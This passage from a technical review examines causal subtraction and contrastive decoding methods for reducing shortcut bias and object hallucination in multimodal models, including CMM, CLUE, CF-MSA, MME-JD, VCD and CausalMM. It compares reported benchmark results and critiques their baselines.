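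Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues include CDMEA in their comparisons, and no other group seems to have published a replication. Other methods have passed CDMEA's scores. With 20% seeds and added pairs, Li and colleagues list EIEA (2025) at 76.9% on FB15K-DB15K and 83.0% on FB15K-YAGO15K, and DMEA (2026) at 80.4% and 89.8%. DMEA is 0.1 points behind RA-MMEA on FB15K-YAGO15K.

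## Variants that choose when and what to subtract

Subtracting at a fixed strength removes good evidence along with bad. In entity alignment, a strength that corrects one match can spoil another for which images are the better clue. One response was to judge the reliability of each image separately. Other researchers still use causal effects but have changed when they subtract them, which modality's effect they subtract, or whether they use the effects in training or in testing.

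### A switch for pedestrian detection

The missed-firefighter example comes from *Causal Mode Multiplexer*, which applies the subtraction to paired colour and thermal images. The usual datasets, KAIST, CVC-14 and FLIR, have no scenes where something hides a person's heat from the thermal camera, so a detector can learn that a region without heat contains no pedestrian.

At night the thermal image may hold the only evidence, so it should not simply be ignored. The method, CMM, determines for each candidate region whether to subtract the thermal image's direct effect. A colour head, a thermal head and a fused head each score the labels "pedestrian" and "background". If the colour and thermal heads give the same label the higher score, CMM ranks the labels by the total effect. Otherwise, it subtracts the direct effect.

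CMM combines the three scores for each label as

h = log [σ(z_m)·σ(z_r)·σ(z_t)]

where z_m, z_r and z_t come from the fused, colour and thermal heads. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so subtracting the thermal-only score leaves

log σ(z_m) + log σ(z_r)

plus a constant, provided the reference scores are the same for both labels. The thermal head's score cancels completely, whereas CF-VQA's similar formula left a small correction. Heat can still influence the result, because the fused head receives thermal features too.

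The table uses invented numbers to show how this works. Each number is the score for "pedestrian" minus the score for "background", so a positive total means a detection.

| Region | Colour head | Thermal head | Fused head | Total | Total without thermal head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian by day | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | not used |
| Pedestrian at night | −1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Firefighter by day | 3 | −4 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
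| Poster of a person | 3 | −4 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 |

The switch corrects the error on the firefighter, but it could also make the model mistake a poster of a person for a pedestrian, since the poster looks human in colour and gives off no body heat. When the heads disagree, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

### Why the fused head has to learn

At night, the subtraction removes the head with the best evidence, and the colour head may favour "background". The fused head alone must then outweigh the colour head. CMM trains it for this by using the subtracted score in the training loss as well as in testing.

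Suppose a night-time pedestrian has a colour lead of −1 and a thermal lead of 4, and the fused head has learned nothing yet, so its lead is 0. Under ordinary training, the total is 3 and the error signal is 0.05. Subtracting the thermal lead makes the total −1 and the error signal 0.73, about 15 times as large. The thermal head can no longer keep the loss low, so the fused head has to learn to recognise pedestrians from the combined features.

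An ablation on KAIST tests this explanation. Average precision measures detection quality, and higher is better. The miss rate is the share of pedestrians that the detector misses, averaged over several levels of false alarms, and lower is better. ROTX-MP is a new test set of people who are visible to the colour camera but not to the thermal camera.

| Detector trained on KAIST | ROTX-MP, average precision (%) | KAIST day, miss rate (%) | KAIST night, miss rate (%) |
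|---|---|---|---|
| Base detector | 21.7 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary training, always subtract in testing | 57.1 | 26.9 | 27.7 |
| Always subtract in training and testing | 56.5 | 12.5 | 9.2 |
| Switch in training and testing (CMM) | 70.4 | 9.6 | 5.9 |

Subtracting only at test time makes the detector miss more than five times as many pedestrians at night. Training on the subtracted score prevents most of the additional misses, as the explanation predicts, and the switch prevents most of the rest.

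### Firefighters, windows and night scenes

ROTX-MP tests whether a detector can find people without thermal evidence. In 737 of its 1,000 image pairs, people stand behind a glass window, which blocks their heat. The other 263 show people in firefighting gear or clothing that hides their heat, along with some ordinary pedestrians for comparison. Eight volunteers posed for the whole set, at distances of up to 15 metres, and the researchers picked the clearest pairs by hand. The dataset covers few people and places.

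CMM's average precision on ROTX-MP was 70.4% after training on KAIST, 35.0% after CVC-14 and 57.1% after FLIR, compared with 21.7%, 13.4% and 12.2% for the base detector. These gains are large, and they reflect a real change of conditions because no training set contained people of this kind. However, the comparison doesn't include a colour-only detector. Since colour is sufficient for everyone in ROTX-MP, such a detector would show how much of the gain requires combining the cameras well.

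With training on FLIR, the switch accounts for nearly all of the gain. Always subtracting in training and testing gave 12.0%, no better than the base detector, possibly because it causes more false alarms. When both heads predict background, CMM keeps the thermal evidence, which helps it reject the region, while a detector that always subtracts removes that evidence.

CMM lowered the overall miss rate by 0.1 points on KAIST and 1.6 points on CVC-14, but it did worse than the base detector at night on KAIST and by day on CVC-14. On KAIST's 797 night images, its miss rate was 5.9%, against 5.1% for the base detector, so it missed about a sixth more pedestrians. The daytime rate on KAIST fell from 10.1% to 9.6%. On CVC-14, the rate fell from 11.1% to 7.7% on the 727 night images but rose from 23.9% to 27.8% by day. For a rescue vehicle that works mainly at night, the KAIST night result would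 matter more than the average.

CMM's claim to the best overall scores is out of date, because the detectors it was compared with are from 2016 to 2022. The ablation remains stronger evidence because it compares versions of the same detector.

### Subtracting the words in sentiment analysis

In sentiment analysis the suspect modality is text. Sun and colleagues, whose example was the word "movie" in negative clips, built a method named CLUE that adds a small text model to an existing multimodal one. It combines their scores with the SUM formula from CF-VQA and ranks the labels by

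log σ(z_t + z_m) − τ·log σ(z_t + c)

where z_t is the text model's score, z_m is the multimodal model's score and τ is the subtraction strength. The reference c is a learned list with a value for each label, and every clip shares it.

CLUE was tested on re-divided versions of two collections of video clips, MOSI and MOSEI. The simulated annealing algorithm swapped clips between two groups until the link between words and sentiment differed clearly from one to the other. One group supplied the training clips and an ordinary test, and the other supplied the out-of-distribution test. A text-only model scored 80.3% on the ordinary MOSEI test and 65.5% on the out-of-distribution one, so the new split penalises reliance on words.

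The table gives accuracy on MOSEI at separating negative from non-negative clips.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary test, original model | Ordinary test, CLUE without subtraction | Shifted test, original model | Shifted test, CLUE with subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAG-BERT | 82.8 | 84.6 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| MISA | 82.2 | 84.5 | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| Self-MM | 83.7 | 84.5 | 74.7 | 77.8 |

CLUE gains 2.7 to 3.8 points on the shifted MOSEI test and 1.7 to 2.4 on the shifted MOSI test, which has only 12 videos. The gain seems to depend on the text branch. Without the separate loss that trains that branch, accuracy on the shifted MOSEI test fell to 73.5–74.5%, about the level of the original models.

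Sun and colleagues use CLUE's total effect for the ordinary test and the subtracted score only for the shifted one, so the ordinary results don't show that subtraction is harmless. They choose the score knowing which test is which, whereas CMM uses the input to determine whether to subtract. CLUE's gains on the ordinary test must come from its other changes, such as training the models to choose a class instead of predicting a number.

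The choice of τ raises the same problem. The grid for τ ran from 0 to 2.5, which allowed much more than full subtraction. Sun and colleagues chose settings by the multimodal model's output on ordinary validation clips, but τ doesn't affect that output, so their description doesn't make clear which data they used to choose τ.

In one of their examples, a negative clip contained the words "example", "they're" and "believe", which had mostly accompanied positive labels in training. The text model and the multimodal model both predicted "positive", and the subtraction changed the answer to "negative". The new answer was correct, but it shows that subtraction can produce a label that neither model predicted. This will often help on a test designed to change the links between words and labels, but it could just as easily spoil a correct answer on clips like those in training.

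All three base models date from around 2020, so their accuracies don't indicate how well current systems perform. Later work on sentiment has turned away from subtraction. *Towards Minimal Causal Representations for Human Multimodal Language Understanding* (2025) argues that counterfactual methods correct only narrowly defined biases. In *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning*, Mai and Han (2026) instead train the representation itself to be stable, and report gains, particularly on shifted and noisy data.

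### Subtracting both text and image

Images, as well as text, can mislead a sentiment model. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Sentiment Analysis Based on Causal Reasoning*, studied Twitter posts with a picture, where a model can miss a complaint because the image is cheerful, or miss a happy scene because the text contains a grim word. In one of their examples, the word "paralysis" led the ordinary model to label a positive post negative.

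Their method, CF-MSA, has text, image and fused branches, again combined with SUM. It can subtract the text effect, the image effect or both. For both, it ranks labels by

2·h(text, image) − h(text only) − h(image only)

Dividing this by two doesn't change the ranking, but it shows that the formula subtracts only half of each effect. Removing one bias and removing both therefore also differ in subtraction strength.

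| Accuracy (%) | MVSA-Single | MVSA-Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 73.2 | 65.5 |
| CF-MSA, text effect subtracted | 76.2 | 67.1 |
| CF-MSA, image effect subtracted | 73.2 | 66.2 |
| CF-MSA, half of each subtracted | 74.8 | 65.8 |

Subtracting text alone worked best on both datasets, which fits the view that text is the dominant modality in sentiment analysis. But the differences are small. MVSA-Single has only 4,511 posts after filtering, so if a tenth of them formed the test set, the gain of 2.9 points would be about 13 posts.

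The reference values mattered more than the choice of modality. CF-MSA learns a separate constant as the reference value for each kind of missing input. When it used one shared constant instead, accuracy on MVSA-Single dropped from 74.8% to 69.9%, below most of the uncorrected models in the comparison.

Chen and colleagues report no out-of-distribution test. They also dropped posts whose text and image had inconsistent labels, where relying on one modality would do the most harm. Their results may show that the ordinary models weighted text badly, but they don't show that the subtraction removed an unstable shortcut.

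### A separate strength for every recommendation

Online shops recommend products partly based on their photographs and descriptions. If shoppers in the training data often bought white T-shirts, a recommender may rank white T-shirts highly for everyone and rarely show anything else. *Improving Item-side Fairness of Multimodal Recommendation via Modality Debiasing* (Shang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses subtraction to give more products a chance of being recommended.

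Their score for a user and an item is y·σ(v)·σ(t), where y is the match computed from all inputs, and v and t are the scores from the photograph and the description alone. To reduce the effect of the photograph, they rank items by

y·σ(v)·σ(t) − s·y\*·σ(v)·σ(t\*)

where the asterisks mark reference values. They do the same for the description and average the two results.

The strength s differs for every user and item. The researchers group items with similar photographs, rank the groups by how often they occur in past purchases, and compare that rank with the item's rank by photograph score for the user. Then

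s = exp(−α·|difference between the two ranks|)

With α = 0.01, s is 1 if the ranks are equal, 0.37 if they are 100 places apart, and nearly zero at 500. The method therefore subtracts a lot from a high-scoring item with a common look but little from one with an unusual look, which keeps a preference that popularity can't explain.

The subtraction doesn't remove the photograph's influence entirely. Both terms contain σ(v), so the result equals σ(v) multiplied by y·σ(t) − s·y\*·σ(t\*). As long as that difference is positive, a higher photograph score still raises the item's score. The bias branch also remained a multiplier when Niu and colleagues ranked RUBi's answers by the total indirect effect.

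Shang and colleagues added the method to five recommenders and tested each on baby products and clothing. Coverage, the share of products that appear in at least one user's top 20 recommendations, rose in all ten cases. The largest rise, from 29.2% to 55.5%, was for a model called MMGCN on clothing. Accuracy was measured by recall, the share of a user's held-out purchases that appear in the top 20, which rose in five cases and fell in five. The same MMGCN model lost about 16% of its recall.

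The Gini index measures how unequally recommendations are spread over products, so a lower value means fairer recommendations. On both datasets, subtracting in full from every item (s = 1) reduced the index on average only about half as much as using the variable strength, which subtracts less from items with unusual content.

However, fairness is a different goal from correcting a shortcut. If many customers really want white T-shirts, recommending fewer of them spreads sales more evenly without correcting any error. The evaluation split purchases at random, so it doesn't test whether the preference for common content would fail when shoppers' tastes change.

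### Counterfactual examples and expert routing

The methods so far subtract the effect of a whole modality, or of a model's interpretation of it. In *Beyond Spurious Signals*, Wu, Huang and Wu (2025) work with multimodal large language models, which take pictures and text and can perform many tasks. They try to subtract only the irrelevant part of the effect. In a dataset of sarcastic posts, for example, the word "weather" and pictures of ceramic mugs appear unusually often with the label "sarcastic".

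To isolate such context, they ask a model to pick out the phrases that matter for the task, and then mask them. For the picture, they ask for a neutral description, record which regions the model attends to while writing it, and mask those regions. What remains should be background, although Wu and colleagues caution that attention does not reliably identify the background.

The simplest of their three methods, MID, subtracts at test time:

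p̃ = p₀ − α·p_i − β·p_t

Here p₀ holds the probabilities for the full input, p_i those for the image context alone and p_t those for the text context alone. They choose α and β by validation score. Their terminology reverses CF-VQA's because they treat the irrelevant context as the mediator, so the natural direct effect is the part they want to keep.

The second method, MCTD, moves the correction into training. It trains the model to give the *wrong* label when shown only the context. If only "weather" and a mug remain from a sarcastic post, the target is "not sarcastic". The trained model then needs no extra computation to answer. But reversing the label teaches the opposite link instead of just removing the original one, much like the subtraction strength of 2 in the green banana example. Equal probability for every label would be a more neutral target.

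The third method, MME-JD, trains three separate models, or *experts*: an ordinary one, one corrected for image context and one corrected for text context. The ordinary expert is used for every post, and a small classifier, the *router*, selects whether to add the output of one, both or neither of the others.

| Accuracy (%) | Sarcasm, Qwen2-VL | Sarcasm, InternVL2.5 | Sentiment, Qwen2-VL | Sentiment, InternVL2.5 |
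|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 86.7 | 85.8 | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| Subtraction in testing (MID) | 87.7 | 86.3 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| Reversed-label training (MCTD) | 88.1 | 86.3 | 70.8 | 71.5 |
| Experts and router (MME-JD) | 88.4 | 86.8 | 72.1 | 71.9 |

The sentiment dataset is MVSA-Multiple, on which Wu and colleagues list CF-MSA at 67.1%. Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.5 both score higher without any correction, so CF-MSA no longer has the best result. Both language models are now far behind current ones.

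MME-JD improves accuracy by 0.8 to 2.3 points but takes about three times as much computation as running the ordinary model. With InternVL2.5 on sentiment, the gain is about as large as the variation between runs. The experts may also be unnecessary. Adding a router to MID gave 72.6% accuracy on sentiment with Qwen2-VL, slightly above MME-JD, though MME-JD did better on a measure that weights the three labels equally.

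The final formula also adds the experts' outputs instead of subtracting. Averaging several separately trained models often improves accuracy even when none of them corrects a bias. On sarcasm, either corrected expert alone gained only 0.3 to 0.5 points. The comparison doesn't include a combination of three ordinary models, which would show how much of MME-JD's gain comes from debiasing.

The router is the weakest part of the design. Under Wu and colleagues' rule, 569 test posts needed some correction, but the router sent 499 of them to the ordinary expert alone. They attribute this to having few such posts in training. With an ideal router that always follows the rule, Qwen2-VL's accuracy on sarcasm rises from 88.4% to 92.4%. They treat 92.4% as the upper limit for their design.

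That limit is probably out of reach, because the ideal router's rule uses the true label, which no real router has. The rule is also doubtful. It counts a context as harmful if the true label is less likely given the context alone than given the full post, but a harmless context would often meet that condition because the important words are missing.

Like CF-MSA, the three methods have been tested only on ordinary test sets. "Weather" and ceramic mugs presumably predict sarcasm about as well in the test posts as in the training posts, so a test set in which they don't would better test the central claim.

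### Causal effects as a guide to training

A causal effect can also guide training without anything being subtracted from the answer scores. In *CMoB*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) remove one modality from a training example and measure how the model's output changes. They call this difference the individual treatment effect, the term for the effect of a treatment on one patient. To estimate the modality's contribution, they combine this effect with the modality's own influence on the output.

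*CMoB* repeats the estimate during training and uses it to choose which modality to strengthen in each example. For instance, the picture may contribute little in a clip of a barking dog filmed in the dark, while the sound may contribute little in another clip. Gradient modulation usually applies one coefficient to a whole encoder, so it can't adjust for individual examples. The *CMoB* abstract claims better results than earlier balancing methods on several benchmarks but makes no claim about shifted data.

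The idea has precedents. For each example, *Enhancing multimodal cooperation via sample-level modality valuation* (2023) retrains the weaker modality more often the less it contributes. Because measuring contributions for every example takes a lot of computation, it also has a faster version that estimates each modality's average contribution from a subset of the data. *Modality-Balanced Learning for Multimedia Recommendation* (2024) measures how much adding a modality changes a recommender's preference between two items. It averages these effects and gives more weight to the weaker modality when the recommender learns from a teacher model.

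All of these methods tend to treat a modality's small contribution as a sign of poor training. *Regularizing modality contribution drift in multimodal continual learning* (2026) argues that a modality may instead contribute little because the task needs little from it, an objection also raised in the dispute over balance. A causal effect can't show which explanation is right, because it measures how much the model currently uses an input, not how much the model could gain from it.

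### The variants compared

For each method that reports several results, the table gives one typical case.

| Method and test case | Dominant modality | Reference input | Fusion | When subtraction applies | Ordinary test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMM, trained on KAIST | Thermal image | "No input" scores for the colour and fused heads | Log of a product | When the colour and thermal heads disagree | Miss rate 8.7% → 8.5% | Average precision 21.7% → 70.4% |
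| CLUE with MAG-BERT, MOSEI | Text | Learned value for each label | SUM | On the shifted test only | Accuracy 82.8% → 84.6%, without subtraction | Accuracy 74.6% → 78.3% |
| CF-MSA, text effect, MVSA-Multiple | Text | Learned constants | SUM | Always | Accuracy 65.6% → 67.1%, against its own baseline | None reported |
| Shang and colleagues' method with VBPR, baby products | Photograph, then description | Constants | Product | Always, with a strength for each user and item | Recall 6.5% → 6.8%; coverage 76% → 88% | None reported |
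| MME-JD with Qwen2-VL, sarcasm | Varies by post | Post with its key content masked | Weighted sum of experts | Never; a router adds corrected experts | Accuracy 86.7% → 88.4% | None reported |
| CMoB | Varies by example | Example with one modality removed | Early or late | Never; the effects guide training | Improvement claimed | None reported |

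## Contrasting predictions with and without the image

*Contrastive decoding* runs a trained multimodal language model once with the real picture and once with a damaged copy, then subtracts the second run's scores from the first's. Researchers use it mainly to reduce *object hallucination*, in which a model mentions things that are not in the picture. The method needs no retraining, but much of its reported benefit disappears in tests with simple controls.

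### Two runs for every token

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, given the picture, the question and the answer so far. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token, while *sampling* draws one at random according to the probabilities.

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, changes the scores before this choice:

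s_vcd(y) = (1 + α)·s(y | v, x) − α·s(y | v′, x)

Here y is a candidate token, v is the picture, v′ is a copy of the picture with random noise added, and x is the question and the answer so far. With the usual setting, α = 1, the formula doubles the score from the real picture and subtracts the score from the noisy copy.

The idea is that noise brings out guesses based on language and on common combinations of objects. As Leng and colleagues added noise to a picture of a black banana among colourful fruit, "black" became less probable, and "yellow" and "green" more probable. With noisy pictures, models also named more objects that are common in the training images or often appear near a dining table.

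As with "tennis" as the colour of a banana, the subtraction can also promote absurd answers. Leng and colleagues therefore add a *plausibility cut-off*. A token stays eligible only if its probability with the real picture is at least a set fraction of the top token's probability, usually a tenth. These invented scores show both steps:

| Next token | Real picture | Noised picture | Contrast, α = 1 | Eligible? |
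|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | Yes |
| yellow | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | Yes |
| tractor | −4.0 | −12.0 | 4.0 | No |

"Yellow" scores highest without the contrast, and "tractor" scores highest with the contrast but no cut-off. Adding the cut-off removes "tractor", whose probability with the real picture is only about 0.2% of that of "yellow", and "black" then scores highest.

### Where the causal reading holds

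The total indirect effect (TIE) was the full score minus the score with only the text present. If the noised picture counts as "no image", the TIE of a token is s(y | v, x) − s(y | v′, x), and the VCD formula becomes

s_vcd(y) = s(y | v, x) + α·TIE(y)

VCD thus adds the TIE to the ordinary score, whereas CF-VQA ranks answers by the TIE alone. Dividing VCD's formula by 1 + α doesn't change the ranking, so under greedy decoding the subtraction strength is β = α/(1 + α). β is one half at α = 1, and no finite α gives full subtraction (β = 1). Under the mutual-information interpretation, half strength suits new data in which a 9-to-1 imbalance between two answers has shrunk to 3 to 1.

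Part of VCD's effect is to make sampling less random, because of the factor 1 + α. If the noised picture gives two tokens equal scores, α = 1 squares the odds between them, so 4 to 1 becomes 16 to 1.

VCD also matches TE minus NDE only loosely because, unlike CF-VQA, it doesn't train a separate question branch to learn the bias. It passes the noised image through the same layers as the real one. The run with the noised image can therefore capture a bias that the fused layers have learned, but it isn't trained to represent that bias.

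Adding noise to a picture also differs from removing it. Faint noise leaves objects visible, and heavy noise is itself evidence about what the picture shows. A model given only static can reasonably answer "no" to "Is there a chair?", whereas the question alone might favour "yes".

Finally, x includes the answer so far, which the model wrote using the real image. After "a man on a surfboard rides a", the word "wave" is likely with or without the image, so the contrast adds little to its score even if the image shows a wave.

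### CausalMM: changing the attention

The models' *attention weights* determine how much each part of the input contributes at each step of processing. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Modality Prior-Induced Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, alter these weights and leave the picture alone. Their method, CausalMM, aims at *modality priors*, the biases that the image encoder and the language model carry in their parameters. In the causal graph, the priors influence both the attention and the output, which makes them confounders. The standard correction, called back-door adjustment, averages over the confounder's values m:

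P(o | do(a)) = Σ_m P(o | a, m)·P(m)

where o is the output and do(a) means setting the attention to a.

In practice, CausalMM computes the token scores ℓ with normal attention, ℓ_v with altered attention in the image encoder, and ℓ_t with altered attention in the language model. The altered weights can be random, equal or reversed, and those in the image encoder can also be shuffled. Random weights worked best. The method then ranks tokens by

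ℓ + γ·[(ℓ − ℓ_v) + (ℓ − ℓ_t)]

where γ sets the strength, and applies the plausibility cut-off. This is VCD with two reference runs. The formula contains no average over m, and none is needed, because a trained model's parameters are fixed and its priors have only one value. Nor does ℓ_t isolate the effect of the text, since the language model's attention covers the image tokens as well.

The main test is POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. The correct answer is "Yes" for half of them. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most common objects ("popular"), or from objects that often appear with those in the picture ("adversarial"). The pictures come from COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA.

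CausalMM raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, an open model, on POPE by 4 to 5 points. Zhou and colleagues also report gains of up to 164 points on MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning, and 143.7 points over the six measures of VLind-Bench, a test of language priors. On free-form answers, the average rating given by the model GPT-4o rose only slightly, from 84.7 to 85.0.

These comparisons have no greedy decoding baseline. Zhou and colleagues state that they sampled in all experiments, although their formula for the next token picks the highest score. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) reports the missing baseline for LLaVA-1.5 on the same benchmark. The table averages accuracy over the three picture sources.

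| LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, accuracy (%) | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, Zhou and colleagues | 83.7 | 79.7 | 76.0 |
| Sampling, Yin and colleagues | 84.0 | 80.0 | 76.7 |
| VCD, Zhou and colleagues | 86.1 | 81.5 | 77.8 |
| CausalMM, Zhou and colleagues | 88.8 | 85.1 | 80.4 |
| Greedy decoding, Yin and colleagues | 88.4 | 85.0 | 81.1 |

The two groups' sampling results agree to within 0.7 points, so the comparison is reasonably fair. It suggests that greedy decoding does about as well as CausalMM, with only one run per token and no causal analysis. Results on MME also support this, since greedy decoding scored 193 points above sampling on the perception tasks alone in tests by Yin and colleagues. The VLind-Bench result is harder to dismiss, because VCD brought no significant gain there with LLaVA-1.5, but it also needs a greedy baseline.

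### A shift towards "Yes"

Yin and colleagues tested VCD and two related methods. Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD) keeps the image and computes its second set of scores with a misleading instruction added to the question. Self-Introspective Decoding (SID) keeps both inputs but, after the first few layers, discards all image tokens except those that received the least attention.

To separate the effect of the contrast from that of the decoding rule, they used greedy decoding throughout. They also built two sham methods unrelated to hallucination. One adds an instruction to answer "Yes" if possible, and the other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close.

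| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, greedy decoding (%) | Accuracy, COCO random | Accuracy, GQA adversarial | "Yes" answers, COCO random | "Yes" answers, GQA adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 87.1 | 80.9 | 39.2 | 54.0 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 78.0 | 46.4 | 63.3 |
| SID | 87.9 | 79.9 | 42.4 | 57.8 |
| Sham: instruction | 87.6 | 80.5 | 40.2 | 55.9 |
| Sham: close calls become "Yes" | 89.6 | 76.4 | 44.2 | 65.9 |
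| Noised picture alone | 76.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 41.3 |

The last row explains the shift. With the noised picture, the model answers "No" more often, presumably because it can't see the object, so subtracting those scores pushes the final answer towards "Yes". If noise brought out imagined objects, the model would instead answer "Yes" more often with the noised picture. The push helped on COCO's random questions, where the model said "Yes" too rarely, but hurt on GQA's adversarial questions, where it already said "Yes" too often. As in the dispute over VQA-CP, the gain depends on the answer frequencies in the test.

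Yin and colleagues believe that VCD still does well on POPE overall because models lean towards "No" on most of its parts. But in their own results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B with greedy decoding, VCD raised accuracy on only two of the nine combinations of image source and question type, and lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points.

Yin and colleagues also question whether language priors cause the errors at all. In one example, LLaVA counted four uncut fruits in a picture, which they treat as a hallucination. The count fell to three, two and then zero as they added noise to the picture, but it stayed at four with VCD. They conclude that the model had failed to connect the word "uncut" to the picture. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, CausalMM changed the answer to an identically worded question from four to three. Altering the model's attention may therefore sometimes help where adding noise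 doesn't, though both examples are selected cases.

### What the cut-off contributes

Suppose a model gives "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, and "No" is correct. Sampling gets the question wrong 8.8% of the time. The cut-off removes "Yes" because 8.8 is less than a tenth of 91.2, so the model always answers "No". To see how much of the reported gain comes from the cut-off, Yin and colleagues applied it to ordinary sampling, without any contrast.

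On GQA's adversarial questions, the cut-off alone raised the accuracy of LLaVA-v1.5-7B from 75.1% to 76.3%, and VCD reached 76.4%. On COCO's random questions, the cut-off raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.4%, while VCD reached 87.8% and gave more "Yes" answers. The cut-off therefore accounts for nearly all of VCD's gain on the GQA questions but less than half on the COCO questions, where the shift towards "Yes" can explain much of the rest.

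Yin and colleagues' description of the cut-off as turning sampling into greedy search is too strong for a threshold of a tenth. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, it still picks the second one 40% of the time. On COCO's random questions, the cut-off closed only about half of the gap between sampling and greedy decoding.

Their results on captions don't depend on "Yes" and "No" answers. The CHAIR measure checks captions for objects absent from the picture. Under greedy decoding, VCD raised the share of captions with at least one such object from 21.6% to 25.4%. Under sampling, VCD raised it from 23.2% to 25.8%, while the cut-off alone lowered it to 22.4%.

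### Constants and random numbers

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with stricter controls in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They used LLaVA-v1.5-7B and two newer open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. The table shows the share of captions for 500 COCO pictures that contain at least one hallucinated object. The contrastive methods use sampling with the cut-off set to 0.1.

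| Captions with a hallucinated object (%) | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the cut-off alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best with every model. Using the cut-off alone did better than combining it with a contrast in five of the six comparisons. The exception was SID on LLaVA, where the 1.6-point difference could be due to chance with 500 pictures. A stricter cut-off of one fifth improved all the VCD and SID scores, but none matched greedy decoding. The rates for LLaVA are more than twice those reported by Yin and colleagues, so only comparisons within each study are meaningful.

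Bendre and colleagues then replaced VCD's adjustment with random numbers of the same average size and spread, and kept the cut-off. The share of LLaVA's captions with a hallucinated object fell from 57.2% to 51.4%. Random numbers this small seldom change which token scores highest, so the control is close to using the cut-off alone. The drop confirms that VCD's adjustment did more harm than random noise.

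Each method's effect on LLaVA's yes/no answers was measured as the change in the log-odds of "Yes" on 9,000 POPE questions. A useful correction would lower these log-odds when the object asked about is not in the image. VCD raised them by an average of 3.32 for wrong "Yes" answers and 3.60 for correct ones, and it raised them for 96.5% of the wrong answers.

The noised run still contained information about the object. A linear probe on its internal representation ranked a picture with the object above one without it 78% of the time. The subtraction largely cancels information the two runs share, which is a direct drawback of using a noised picture instead of no picture.

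The simplest control adds the same constant to the "Yes" score for every question, so the adjustment uses no information about the image. The best constant got 86.9% of answers right, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, 85.0% for both VCD and ICD, and 85.9% for SID. Bendre and colleagues chose that constant using the test questions themselves, but fitting one number to 9,000 questions can't raise accuracy much. Using VCD's average shift as the constant also beat VCD, with 86.5%.

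SID is a partial exception to Bendre and colleagues' claim that the contrast carries no signal. It raised "Yes" by 1.61 for wrong answers and 3.11 for correct ones, so it distinguished them to some extent. The researchers reply that hallucination explains less than 3% of the variation in SID's shift, though that percentage is low partly because only 7% of the "Yes" answers were wrong. Even so, using SID's average shift as a constant scored 86.4%, higher than SID itself.

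### Measuring the contrast directly

Bendre and colleagues report that all three methods raised the scores of hallucinated object words in the captions more often than they lowered them, but their argument from this result fails. Adding the same number to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a rise by itself is harmless. The adjustment also helped select the words in the finished captions, which makes those words more likely to be ones whose scores it raised.

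In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) correctly state that the contrast helps a real object A against an imagined object B only if Δ_A is greater than Δ_B, where Δ is a token's score with the real picture minus its score in the second run.

By this standard, SID looks better in the appendix to Bendre and colleagues' study. Among the ten highest-scoring candidates at each step, SID's average adjustment was larger for real objects than for imagined ones in all three models: 0.51 against −0.19 for LLaVA, 0.57 against 0.23 for Qwen, and 1.08 against 0.43 for InternVL. VCD showed no consistent difference. These averages combine many steps, so they only suggest how the adjustments changed the scores of competing words relative to each other.

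The *CONCOR* benchmark makes the comparison at a single step, using 2,000 COCO pictures, each with a five-option question about which objects are present. Some of the wrong options are objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. For each question, Chen and colleagues subtract the average Δ of the wrong options from that of the right ones, before applying any cut-off. Some methods consistently favoured the right objects, while others made strong corrections but also introduced more errors. A larger α improved some methods and made others worse.

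In the reported results on POPE, AvisC, which builds its second run by manipulating the image representation, differed from VCD. AvisC raised correct "Yes" answers from 74.4% to 76.0% of the questions about present objects, and lowered false ones from 8.1% to 7.0% of the questions about absent objects. VCD raised both, to 76.6% and 10.4%, and left accuracy unchanged. A constant shift toward "Yes" or "No" can't produce AvisC's pattern, but less random sampling could. The result is therefore evidence for AvisC only if AvisC and the baseline used the same decoding rule and cut-off.

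*CONCOR* also gives a reason why caption tests may be too harsh. Under sampling, all five contrastive methods it examined made captions more descriptive. When Chen and colleagues started captions with a more descriptive opening that named no additional objects, the share of captions with a hallucination rose from 20.0% to 31.7%. A contrast could therefore choose the right object at one step and still cause an error later by changing the caption's style, although the error matters just as much to someone reading the caption.

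### Learned negative images

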